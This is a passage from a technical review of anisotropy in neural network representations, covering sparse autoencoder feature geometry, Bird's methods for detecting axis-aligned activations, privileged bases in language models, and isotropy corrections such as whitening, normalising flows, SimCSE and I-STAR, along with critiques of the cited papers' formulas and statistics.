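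The baselines may also be too easy to beat, because two features with similar directions tend to respond to similar inputs, whatever the inputs mean. A harder test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on random vectors with the same covariance as the real hidden states and the same similarity between nearby tokens. Researchers could then measure how closely its lobes matched its geometry. The specialisation in code would still need another explanation, because random vectors have no subject matter.

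At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix with those of an isotropic Gaussian. The 100 largest eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. The middle layers were therefore the most anisotropic, and they suggest that this could reflect a bottleneck that compresses information. But the unevenness is mild. By this fit, the first eigenvalue in layer 12 should be about nine times the hundredth. The participation ratio of these 100 directions should be about 70, compared with about 93 for an exponent of −0.25.

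Li and colleagues also used a Gaussian with the same covariance as a baseline for clustering. A Gaussian has the highest entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) possible for a given covariance, so any shortfall indicates further structure. They define "clustering entropy" as this shortfall. They conclude that features cluster most strongly in the middle layers, but also report that clustering entropy is lowest there, which by their definition would mean the least clustering. The published formula for the Gaussian's entropy also omits a factor of one half in the term that depends on the eigenvalues. If the code had the same error, the comparison between layers would be unreliable. The baseline is a good choice, but this result needs to be recalculated.

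### How uneven is GPT-2's feature dictionary?

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, measured a sparse autoencoder dictionary for each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Each contains N = 24,576 features in D = 768 dimensions. If X is the matrix whose columns are the features, scaled to length 1, two matrices describe their spread:

Σ_X = XXᵀ and E_X = (D/N)Σ_X − I.

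Franco and colleagues report operator norms between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, but attribute them to Σ_X in one place and to E_X in others. For these matrices, the operator norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of Σ_X add up to 24,576 and average 32, so the largest must be at least 32, which rules out values as low as 10. The range must therefore refer to E_X, whose norm is 0 when the spread is perfectly even.

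Random directions are the right baseline here, because random data with the same covariance would reproduce the eigenvalues by construction. For 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts a norm of about 0.4, so the unevenness in GPT-2's dictionaries is far beyond chance, though modest in absolute terms. The strongest direction accounts for 1.4% (11/768) of the features' total squared length at a norm of 10 and 7.3% at a norm of 55, compared with 0.13% if the squared length were spread evenly.

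Franco and colleagues did not centre the features, so these figures reflect both a common shift and variance concentration. The figures still limit the size of the shift, because the squared length of the mean cannot exceed the strongest direction's share. The average cosine between features is therefore at most about 0.07, compared with 0.6 or more between hidden states in most of GPT-2's layers. A likely reason for the difference is the constant vector b, which can absorb the component that all the hidden states share, allowing the features to spread out.

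### Concepts in an image model

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2. They compared the features' directions with random ones and with a Grassmannian arrangement, which keeps the largest similarity between any two directions as small as possible. Most features were nearly perpendicular to each other, but compared with either baseline, more pairs were very similar or very opposed, and the variation was concentrated in fewer directions. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions and represented the two ends of one scale. The features did not cluster around the coordinate axes.

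For each of three tasks (classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth), Fel and colleagues selected the 100 most useful concepts. The concepts in each set were more similar to one another than randomly chosen concepts from the same dictionary, and they spanned fewer effective dimensions. Because both sets came from the same dictionary, its general anisotropy cannot explain the difference. Selection might explain part of it, because concepts chosen for their alignment with the same few output directions will tend to resemble each other.

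Unlike Li and colleagues, they found only a weak relation between concepts being active together and having similar directions. They add that some positive relation may be intrinsic to any method that reconstructs its input as a linear sum. This is another reason to doubt that random directions are a sufficient baseline for the lobes in Gemma.

The method also builds some anisotropy into the dictionary. To make the results reproducible, Fel and colleagues required every concept to be a weighted average of real hidden states, which they approximated by 128,000 cluster centres. If the hidden states share a component or vary mostly along a few directions, their weighted averages will tend to as well. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary's uneven spread is consistent with anisotropy in the hidden states. Comparing the dictionary with random weighted averages of the same cluster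 centres would show how much of the unevenness is inherited. The opposed pairs still rule out a strict cone, because two weighted averages can point in exactly opposite directions only if the hidden states do not all lie on one side of the origin.

Within a single image, the hidden states of the patches form a smooth, low-dimensional cloud. Position in the image accounts for some of this, and the directions that encode it shrink to nearly two dimensions in the last layers, as expected for points on a flat picture. But when Fel and colleagues removed those directions, the overall arrangement hardly changed, and colouring each patch by its first three principal components still traced the outlines of objects. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because random vectors that vary gradually across an image would also produce smooth maps. However, DINOv2's maps also follow the outlines of objects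 and give similar colours to corresponding parts of different images, which maps of such random vectors would not do.

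## Do activations gather around particular axes, and at what angular scale?

High kurtosis shows that a network's coordinate axes are special, but not where the vectors gather. Consider vectors of length √24 in 24 dimensions. A fraction p of them lie exactly on the coordinate axes, shared equally among the axes and their two signs. Every coordinate of the others is +1 or −1 at random, so they lie on the diagonals, 78 degrees from the nearest axis. Whatever p is, the mean is zero and the covariance matrix is the identity, so the average cosine is 0 and IsoScore is 1. The kurtosis of each coordinate is

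24p + (1 − p) = 1 + 23p,

which equals the Gaussian value of 3 when p = 2/23. A cloud with 9% of its vectors on the axes and 91% on the diagonals therefore looks Gaussian by all three measures. Each of them averages over the whole cloud, so finding the clusters takes a measurement that varies with direction.

### The rotating spotlight

Bird's Spotlight Resonance Method counts the vectors inside a cone while the cone turns. The user supplies a list of privileged directions, usually those of the network's activation function, and then follows these steps:

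1. Choose two privileged directions of length 1, a and b, which define a plane through the origin.
2. Turn a test direction s through a full circle in that plane, starting from a. If a and b are perpendicular, s(θ) = a cos θ + b sin θ.
3. At each angle θ, count the activations whose cosine similarity with s(θ) is at least a threshold ε.
4. Repeat this for every pair of privileged directions, and plot each plane's curve along with the mean curve.
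5. Put the privileged directions themselves through the same procedure, as a reference.

The quantity on the vertical axis is the share of activations inside the cone:

f(θ) = (number of activations x with x·s(θ)/|x| ≥ ε) / (number of activations).

Activations that spread evenly over all directions give a flat curve. If they gather around perpendicular privileged axes, the curve peaks every 90 degrees, at the same angles as the reference. If they gather midway between the axes, the curve peaks where the reference is low, which Bird calls anti-alignment. Because the cone rotates through a full circle, the method also detects clusters on the negative side of an axis, which methods based only on strongly positive activations miss.

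### The width of the cone

The threshold sets the angular scale, since a cone with threshold ε has a half-angle of φ = arccos ε. On a sphere in n dimensions, the points at angle t from the cone's centre line form a smaller sphere of radius sin t, whose area is proportional to sinⁿ⁻² t. The share of evenly spread vectors inside the cone is therefore

P = ∫₀^φ sinⁿ⁻² t dt / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻² t dt.

Bird gives an equivalent formula, but the printed version equals 1 instead of ½ at a half-angle of 90 degrees, so its results need halving. The table shows the correct shares for the two layer sizes used in most of the experiments.

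| Threshold ε | Half-angle | Share inside, 10 dimensions | Share inside, 24 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.0016 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.026 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.059 | 0.0055 |

Suppose we apply the method to 10,000 images in a layer with 24 neurons. At a threshold of 0.5, we would expect about 55 of them to fall in the cone by chance. At 0.9, we would expect only 0.000005, so even a handful of images in the cone is strong evidence of a cluster. An empty cone is much less informative, because the activations could be evenly spread, loosely clustered around the axis, or tightly clustered in a direction the spotlight doesn't cover.

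Widening the cone captures more points but lowers angular resolution. Even a cluster of zero width stays inside the cone while it turns through twice its half-angle, which is 52 degrees at ε = 0.9 and 120 degrees at ε = 0.5. Below ε = 0.71, the half-angle exceeds 45 degrees and the cone can hold two perpendicular axes at once. The count is then highest halfway between them, so perfectly aligned activations produce the pattern expected from anti-aligned ones. The reference curve changes in the same way, so it is essential for interpreting results from wide cones.

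### Moving the privileged axes

Bird tested the method on autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. To make the activation function the only part of the network that favoured any axes, Bird trained with momentum gradient descent instead of Adam and used no normalisation or regularisation. Bird chose reconstruction for the same reason, because a classifier with one output per class has preferred axes built into its last layer.

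The activation function was a version of tanh that acts along axes of the experimenter's choice:

σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ,

where the bᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1. If they are the neuron axes, this is ordinary tanh. Bird rotated them away from the neuron axes, so the experiment could separate the effect of the function from anything special about neurons. In the smaller networks, the layer under study also came before any activation function. Tanh limits its outputs to a cube, but that could not shape these activations directly, so any alignment had to arise through training.

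The main example was a small MNIST network with 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions, which were the positive and negative directions of 24 rotated axes. At ε = 0.9, the curves were close to zero before training and oscillated in step with the reference afterwards. In a network with 10 neurons, Bird compared three sets of directions on the same activations and found that the activations had aligned with the function's rotated axes. The privileged directions gave a clear oscillation, random directions gave none, and the neuron axes gave only a small peak that was out of step.

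The main example also suggests a different kind of anisotropy. In some planes the oscillation had an amplitude of around 90% of the images, while in many others it was nearly zero. Bird interprets this as clustering around only some of the privileged directions. But if 90% of the images lie in a single cone at ε = 0.9, the mean unit vector has a component of at least 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71 along the centre of that cone, so the average cosine is at least 0.71², or 0.5. The activations would then have a large common shift along one privileged axis, much like the rogue dimension in XLNet. Each axis lies in 23 of the 276 planes, which fits the mixture of large and near-zero amplitudes.

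Such a shift is likely with MNIST because most of each image is background, which Bird's scaling sets to −1. An untrained network would also have the shift, but in a direction unrelated to the chosen axes, so the spotlight would miss it. Training seems to have turned the shift towards an axis. Subtracting the mean before counting would show how much clustering remains.

The alignment was not always as sharp. A few networks showed no signal until Bird lowered the threshold to about 0.7. Nor did activations always gather on the privileged directions themselves. Bird also tried functions built on more or fewer directions, spaced as evenly as possible:

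| Neurons | Privileged directions | Network | Threshold | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 48 | small, MNIST | 0.9 | aligned |
| 10 | 20 | large, CIFAR | 0.8 | aligned, but diffuse |
| 24 | 25 | small, CIFAR | 0.8 | anti-aligned |
| 10 | 40 | large, MNIST | 0.8 | aligned |
| 24 | 96 | large, MNIST | 0.6 | anti-aligned, very diffuse |

With one more direction than neurons, the small networks were anti-aligned and the large ones aligned, and Bird could not explain why. The result with 96 directions is the least secure, because the untrained network already showed a regular pattern at that threshold. The privileged directions influence where activations gather, but nobody can yet predict whether they will gather on the directions or between them.

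### Removing the privileged axes

Moving the axes does not show what happens without any. In a follow-up, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that treats all directions alike:

elementwise: f(x) = (tanh x₁, …, tanh xₙ)

rotation-symmetric: f(x) = tanh(|x|) x/|x|.

The rotation-symmetric function changes only the length of a vector. Rotating its input rotates its output, so it has no privileged axes. It agrees with the elementwise function along the neuron axes and differs elsewhere. In 18 dimensions, both functions shorten a vector of length 2 to 0.96 if it lies on a neuron axis. If the vector lies on the main diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the elementwise function shortens it only to 1.86, while the rotation-symmetric one still shortens it to 0.96.

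For this comparison, Bird replaced the spotlight with the Privileged-Plane Projective method. It also takes two privileged directions at a time, but it projects each activation onto their plane and plots the two coordinates. It keeps an activation only if the projection is more than 0.75 times the original length, meaning that the vector lies within 41 degrees of the plane. It then overlays the plots for all planes. Unlike the spotlight, this method preserves vector lengths and does not spread a tight cluster over the width of a cone.

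Bird trained five CIFAR autoencoders with each function and studied a layer of 18 neurons. In the elementwise networks, activations formed narrow beams, some along the axes and some along the diagonals of the planes, and these beams sharpened during training. In the rotation-symmetric networks, activations spread continuously with no consistent alignment. Deeper rotation-symmetric networks did form some clusters, but mostly away from the neuron axes. Bird thinks these clusters reflect the task or the data.

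The plotting method can itself create artefacts. Each neuron axis lies in 17 of the 153 planes, so the overlay repeats any chance excess or shortage of activations near an axis 17 times, but averages over different activations elsewhere. Bird produced faint axis-aligned patterns from Gaussian noise with this method. These patterns were far too weak to account for the beams, but they are a reason to ignore slight alignments in the rotation-symmetric plots.

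Bird also reports that the number of points passing the threshold in the elementwise networks rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training, and takes this to mean that the great majority of activations joined the beams. But the method counts an activation once for every plane it lies close to, and a vector near one axis is close to all 17 planes that contain it. The 200,000 points could therefore come from fewer than 12,000 of CIFAR's 50,000 training images.

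The rotation-symmetric networks stayed at about 2,000 points, and this is not what an even spread would give. An evenly spread vector passes the threshold for a given plane with probability

(1 − ε²)^((n − 2)/2) = 0.4375⁸ ≈ 0.0013.

Over 153 planes and 50,000 images, that comes to about 10,000 points. The activations therefore lay near the planes less often than chance would predict. A shift shared by all the activations, in a direction far from the planes, would explain this. Such a shift is likely because the pixel values in this experiment were never negative. The activations were spread continuously, but probably not isotropically.

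A bigger limitation is that the method cannot detect activations along the main diagonals. A vector with 18 equal coordinates keeps a third of its length when projected onto a plane of two axes, far below the threshold of 0.75. In some deeper elementwise networks the plots were emptier than those of the rotation-symmetric networks, and Bird infers that the missing activations had gathered on these diagonals. That is possible, but an empty plot can't confirm it. The spotlight has the same limitation, because it too turns only in planes of two privileged directions.

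### Symmetry or formula?

Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU to test whether the beams come from symmetry or from some other property of tanh, such as its upper and lower limits. Leaky-ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so it has no such limits, but it still acts on each coordinate separately. The standard version again produced beams, while a rotation-symmetric version spread the activations more evenly.

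The shape of the beams is the best evidence that an activation function's symmetry affects where activations gather. Swapping coordinates or flipping their signs before applying tanh has the same effect as doing so afterwards. Leaky-ReLU has only the swapping symmetry, because it treats positive and negative inputs differently. In the layer before the first activation function, standard Leaky-ReLU mostly gave two opposite beams along a single diagonal. Bird then built two versions of Leaky-ReLU that keep its general form but also respect sign flips, and their beams tended to follow the axes, much as they do with tanh.

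Bird suggests that the single diagonal points towards the region where all coordinates have the same sign. The activations in those beams cannot lie along the main diagonal, because the method would have discarded any that did. They must have only two or three dominant coordinates of similar size to appear on a plane's diagonal. Bird judged all these patterns by eye and acknowledges that the work lacks a suitable statistic.

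The explanation Bird offers starts from the gradient. One training step on an input x changes a layer's output z by

−η(|x|² + 1) Jg,

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss after the activation function, and J is the matrix of that function's derivatives. For elementwise tanh, J multiplies each coordinate of g by 1 − tanh²(zᵢ). At z = (2, 0.2), a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.07, 0.96), so the step runs almost entirely along the second axis. With the rotation-symmetric function, J treats the direction of z differently from directions perpendicular to it, but the neuron axes play no part. This explains why elementwise training depends on the axes. It does not explain where the activations end up, because the calculation covers a single step and leaves the rest of the network fixed.

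### Reconstruction error

Bird argues that clustering may harm a network by discarding information that a continuous representation would keep. Bird's preliminary evidence is that rotation-symmetric tanh reconstructed images better than elementwise tanh in every comparison on CIFAR images standardised pixel by pixel, and in all but one on standardised MNIST images. Results with the original pixel values were mixed. In one CIFAR network with 32 neurons, elementwise tanh on the original values had the lowest error of all. With Leaky-ReLU, the rotation-symmetric version did much better than the elementwise one.

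The design of these networks makes the errors hard to interpret. Each one ends with a linear map plus a constant, from n numbers to all the pixels of the image, so every reconstruction lies in an n-dimensional flat subspace, however many layers come before. On the training images, no such network can have a lower error than principal component analysis with n components, and a network without activation functions could match it. Adding activation functions therefore can't lower the best achievable training error, and the test mostly measures how little each of them disturbs a linear map.

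This could explain why the rotation-symmetric Leaky-ReLU did so well, since it only shortens long vectors by a fixed amount. It would also explain why adding layers often increased the error. A fairer test would use a task on which networks with activation functions can beat linear ones.

### Are interpretable axes an artefact?

Bird concludes from these experiments that axis alignment, and the neurons that seem to represent single concepts, result from a design choice and are not fundamental to deep learning. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) goes further and calls the individual neuron an "induced artefact" of that choice.

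A network with rotation-symmetric activation functions can be written with many different sets of neurons, none of which is the true one. Suppose a weight matrix W connects two layers of such a network. Any matrix can be written as W = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Λ is zero except on its diagonal. Because the activation functions commute with rotations, we can move Qᵀ into the weights before this layer and R into the weights after it. The network still computes the same function, but W has become Λ, which connects each neuron to at most one neuron in the other layer. With elementwise activation functions, only reorderings of the neurons and a few other simple changes are possible.

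The experiments support this conclusion more strongly for the orientation of clusters than for their content. An elementwise function can turn activations towards the neuron axes, but what those axes represent may still come from the data. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves this for an idealised network whose design forces the code onto the neuron axes. The network has exactly as many neurons as its data has underlying variables. If its activations cannot be negative, and it has the smallest average squared activation among all the best solutions, then each neuron encodes exactly one variable, up to a positive scale. The result does not carry over directly to language models, which probably represent many more features than they have neurons.

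*Contravariance Theory* (2026) examines when two settings of the weights in a layer with ReLU, or its smooth version softplus, can represent the same function. When the function determines the weights, it also fixes the hidden axes, except for their order and, with ReLU, a positive scale for each. The neurons in such a layer are as real as the function, although a layer with a different activation function could compute the same function without them.

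Bird's evidence about what these directions represent is limited. In a CIFAR network, Bird counted activations in the cone around a direction, subtracted those in the opposite cone, and compared the results across image classes. Along one privileged direction, ships and aeroplanes were strongly negative, while frogs, horses and trucks were positive. Bird interprets this as a detector of sky and water, and describes another direction, with aeroplanes at one end and dogs and frogs at the other, as a possible detector of eyes. Bird selected the planes containing these directions by hand and interpreted the results subjectively. Average colour might explain the first example equally well. The follow-up did not repeat the test on rotation-symmetric networks, so we do not know whether their activations have equally interpretable directions that point elsewhere.

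Axis clustering can also have causes other than activation functions. Adam can produce outliers on the axes of a transformer's hidden states, where no elementwise function acts directly. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that the training objective can single out axes too. Matryoshka learning trains the first few coordinates of a representation to be useful without the rest, so that users can shorten it. Rotating the coordinates would undo this, and the coordinates that carry most information about the task end up with the largest values. These axes are useful by design, so it would be misleading to call them an artefact.

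### Evidence from language models

Bird's experiments use small, fully connected autoencoders with at most 32 neurons in the layer under study. Other researchers do not yet seem to have replicated the two methods or tried them on a language model. Scale would be one obstacle, since a layer with 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million planes, and an evenly spread vector would fall inside a cone at ε = 0.5 with a probability below 10⁻²⁵⁷. To catch any vectors by chance, the threshold would have to be closer to 0.05, where the cone is almost half the sphere in angular terms.

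A single large coordinate could still dominate the result. The earlier example, a hidden state with one coordinate of size 100 and 4,095 of size 1, has a cosine of 0.84 with the large coordinate's axis. If most tokens share that large coordinate, as they do in models with residual sinks, those tokens would all appear in the same cone. Researchers would have to remove the common shift before looking for other clusters.

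In the nearest test in language models, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined whether individual axes have similar roles in different models (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*). They recorded hidden states for 627 sentences in twelve models, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mamba. They averaged over the tokens of each sentence, leaving out the first token and any final punctuation mark, which had enormous activations. For each coordinate in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the coordinate in another model that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after randomly rotating the hidden states.

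If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference. The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all twelve comparisons. Rotation also reduced the correlation with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. But a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original axes, so most of what the models share does not lie along single coordinates.

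Similar tests on vision networks gave similar results. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that coordinate axes matched above chance between image classifiers with different random starting points and architectures. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks than in language models.

Part of the effect in language models could come from concentrated variance. A random rotation mixes every coordinate into each new axis. If a few coordinates vary far more than the others, they dominate every new axis, and the activations along those axes become nearly the same, leaving fewer good matches. Giving every coordinate equal variance before the rotation would remove this problem.

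The test also does not measure whether hidden states gather around the axes. Correlation depends on how a coordinate varies across sentences, so a coordinate can have a close match in another model even if no hidden state points near its axis. The angular scale of any clustering in language models is still unknown.

The advantage of the original axes appears to be mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models, at five sizes, that differed only in random seed and data order. The gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came late in training.

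They suggest that the feed-forward networks pass their preferred axes on to the hidden state. Inside these networks, an elementwise function distinguishes the axes of individual neurons from other directions, and Adam might then encourage each neuron to write mainly to a few coordinates of the hidden state. Activation functions would then influence the hidden states indirectly, even where none is applied to them. The experiment did not vary the activation function or the optimiser. Training otherwise identical transformers with elementwise and rotation-symmetric functions, each with and without Adam, would separate the two causes.

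## Does making representations more isotropic improve a model?

Making a trained model's vectors more isotropic before comparing them often brings cosine similarity closer to human judgements, but it leaves the model's own predictions unchanged. Training models to learn more isotropic vectors has mostly failed to improve the models, and in one set of experiments less isotropic hidden states worked slightly better.

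### Removing the mean and the top components

An early correction, by Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, was designed for fixed word vectors such as those of word2vec and GloVe. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every vector v, which gives ṽ = v − μ.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centred vectors.
3. Remove the first D of them: v′ = ṽ − Σ (uᵢ·ṽ)uᵢ, with the sum running from 1 to D.

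The first step removes the common shift, and the third reduces variance concentration. As a rule of thumb, D is about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, or 3 for 300-coordinate vectors. Mu and Viswanath found that the top components largely encoded word frequency, which has little to do with meaning.

The corrected vectors did slightly better on word similarity, word categories, analogies, sentence similarity and text classification. The paper gives the average improvement in word similarity as 1.7% in one place and 2.3% in another. The correction made GloVe's results worse on one test of 65 word pairs.

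*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the method to hidden states, but its listing makes a small error in the third step by projecting the original v instead of the centred ṽ. Every vector then keeps a component of −uᵢ·μ along each direction the method was supposed to remove, so part of the common shift comes back. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) avoids this error by using the centred vectors.

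### Whitening and flows

Averaging BERT's hidden states over a sentence gives a sentence vector, but the cosine similarities between these vectors match human similarity ratings poorly. In 2020 and 2021, several groups blamed anisotropy and tried to correct it without retraining BERT.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, used whitening:

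x̃ = (x − μ)UΛ^(−1/2),

where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. The new covariance matrix is the identity, so the vectors are isotropic in the strict sense. Keeping only the first k columns also makes the vectors shorter. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) proposed the same transformation.

Whitening gives more weight to directions with little variance. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, and two sentence vectors differ from the mean by (10, 1) and (10, −1). Whitening turns these into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which lowers their cosine from 0.98 to 0. This helps if the second coordinate carries meaning and hurts if it is noise, which may be why dropping the lowest-variance components often improved the results.

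Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, had used a more flexible correction called a normalising flow. They trained an invertible network f to turn Gaussian noise into BERT's sentence vectors, then ran it backwards to map the sentence vectors to an isotropic Gaussian. For each sentence vector u, training maximises

log p(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(u)/∂u|,

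where p is the density of the Gaussian. The first term alone would pull every sentence to the origin, where the density is highest. The second penalises the network for squeezing the vectors together, so they spread out to fill the Gaussian. BERT itself stays fixed.

Both groups tested their methods on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table averages the published rank correlations, multiplied by 100. The groups fitted each correction either to the benchmark's own sentences, without their ratings, or to sentences from another collection.

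| Correction | Fitted to | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| Flow | other sentences | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Whitening | other sentences | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Flow | benchmark sentences | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Whitening | benchmark sentences | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| Whitening, shortened vectors | benchmark sentences | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues highlight an average gain of 8.16 points, which they got with BERT-large and a flow trained on benchmark sentences. With BERT-base and a flow trained on other sentences, the gain was 1.7 points. Whitening did about as well as the flow overall, although it needs only a mean and a covariance matrix.

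Perfect isotropy did not always improve comparisons. On SICK-R, one of the seven benchmarks, whitening BERT-base's vectors lowered the correlation from 63.75 to 60.6. Whitening also helped less with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT already trained on labelled sentence pairs. Whitening fitted to the benchmark sentences raised Sentence-BERT-base's average from 75.0 to 76.6.

Whitening is still used, and not only on the BERT vectors it was meant to correct. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it before using cosine similarity to choose training examples for language models.

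### Contrastive training

Later in 2021, a better method made these corrections less important for sentence similarity. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, trained the encoder to produce vectors that work well with cosine similarity in the first place. They passed each sentence through BERT twice with different dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training. This gave two slightly different vectors, hᵢ and hᵢ⁺. The loss for sentence i in a batch is

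−log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ],

where τ is a constant. Training pulls the two vectors of each sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. The average correlation on the seven benchmarks was 76.3, which was 4.2 points above the previous best. With labelled sentence pairs it was 81.6.

The push acts on both the common shift and variance concentration. When there are many other sentences and the cosines are small compared with τ, the corresponding part of the loss is approximately

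(average cosine)/τ + (variance of the cosines)/(2τ²).

The first term grows with the common shift. For unit vectors with a mean of zero, the variance of their cosines is one over the participation ratio, so the second term falls as the variance spreads over more directions. Gao, Yao and Chen argue that their loss evens out the singular values, but their argument uses a lower bound that contains only the average dot product, so on its own the bound concerns the common shift.

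Their experiments also show that spreading vectors out is not enough. When they used the same dropout for both copies of a sentence, training still spread the vectors more evenly, but sentences with similar meanings moved apart too, and the correlation on one benchmark's development set was 43.6, compared with 82.5 for the standard method. *SemCSE* (2025) reports that performance with the standard method peaked after about 1,000 steps, and suggests that by then the vectors were spread widely enough and the model could learn nothing more from the method about which sentences belong together.

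Contrastive training is still used. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) applies it to texts in ancient languages. The success of contrastive training is only partly evidence that isotropy improves a model, because the training changes both which sentences are neighbours and how evenly their embeddings are spread.

### Calibrating models for other tasks

Most language models classify or generate text, and their users never compare hidden states by angle. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, tested whether isotropy helps with such tasks. They fine-tuned models with each of three methods:

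- cosine regularisation, the penalty on average cosine that Gao, He and colleagues had proposed for token embeddings
- spectrum control, which pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly falling curve and so spreads out its variance
- the normalising flow described above.

In tests of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, only two of about 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, which is what chance would produce at the 5% level. Spectrum control sometimes prevented the models from learning. On a test of grammaticality, each of the three models gave the same answer for every sentence.

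Spectrum control also made translation worse. In German-to-English translation, it raised the isotropy score of the output matrix from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.8 to 16.3. Cosine regularisation and the flow changed neither number much, though the flow took about ten times as much computation.

Ding and colleagues advise against calibrating transformers to improve their performance. The advice is sound for these methods, but the experiments are a weaker test of isotropy itself. In translation and summarisation, only spectrum control made the output matrix noticeably more isotropic, and isotropy scores were already at least 0.88 without it. Spectrum control also reshapes a pretrained matrix within a short fine-tuning run, and this disruption could explain the drop in performance. Coupled Adam, which keeps output embeddings nearly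 centred from the start of training, caused no comparable drop.

### Making hidden states less isotropic

Rudman and Eickhoff built a penalty that could increase or decrease isotropy. It had to work on small batches, where sampling error makes even an isotropic cloud of points look anisotropic. Their 768-dimensional test cloud has a true IsoScore of about 0.87, but by the sampling rule given earlier, a batch of 700 points from it would score only about 0.44.

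Their solution, IsoScore\*, blends the batch's covariance matrix Σ_X with a more reliable one, Σ_S, estimated from 250,000 tokens:

Σ_ζ = (1 − ζ)Σ_X + ζΣ_S.

The number ζ, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture, and IsoScore\* is the ordinary IsoScore of Σ_ζ. Rudman and Eickhoff differentiate IsoScore\* through the eigenvalues of Σ_ζ, but they could avoid computing eigenvalues. The participation ratio determines IsoScore, and it can be computed directly from the matrix's entries, as the square of the sum of the diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries.

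The regulariser, I-STAR, adds this measure to the ordinary training loss:

loss = task loss + λ(1 − IsoScore\*).

A positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative λ discourages it. The measure covers the hidden states of all layers together, so training can change whichever layers help most.

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT (a smaller relative) and DistilBERT on nine tasks, using five random seeds for each experiment. The tasks were two each in sentiment, inference and paraphrase detection, and one each in grammaticality, sentence similarity and question answering. I-STAR with a negative λ, which makes representations less isotropic, beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, lost in five and tied in one. The average gain was about 0.35 points, and individual results ranged from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 1.2.

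These differences are small, and I-STAR had the advantage of extra tuning. Rudman and Eickhoff searched over six values of λ and four of ζ, neither of which is a setting in ordinary fine-tuning. Picking the best of many noisy results can produce a small gain by itself, but it would not make performance tend to fall as isotropy rose, which is the trend they found across values of λ.

They also tested cosine regularisation on the last layer's hidden states. It moved the mean towards zero, mainly along one coordinate, but left IsoScore\* between 0.004 and 0.007 (a participation ratio of about 4 to 6). Reducing the common shift did not help these models either. Performance was worse than with ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 combinations, and 0.7 points lower on average across all 27.

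Rudman and Eickhoff cite research on stochastic gradient descent as further support for anisotropy. But that research concerns uneven noise in the updates to a network's weights, not an uneven spread of hidden states. They acknowledge that fine-tuning is a limited test because it gives a model little time to reorganise the hidden states it learned in pretraining. A model trained for isotropy from the start might behave differently.

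### Do clusters rule out isotropy?

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh give a mathematical reason why isotropy might hurt classification. They argue that a linear classifier works best when the vectors of each class form a tight cluster far from the other classes, and that a set of vectors with well-defined clusters cannot be isotropic.

They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, it takes the average distance to points in the nearest other class, subtracts the average distance to other points in the same class, and divides by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated and distances within each class are short. They argue that isotropy requires long distances between all pairs of points, including those in the same class, so it conflicts with clustering.

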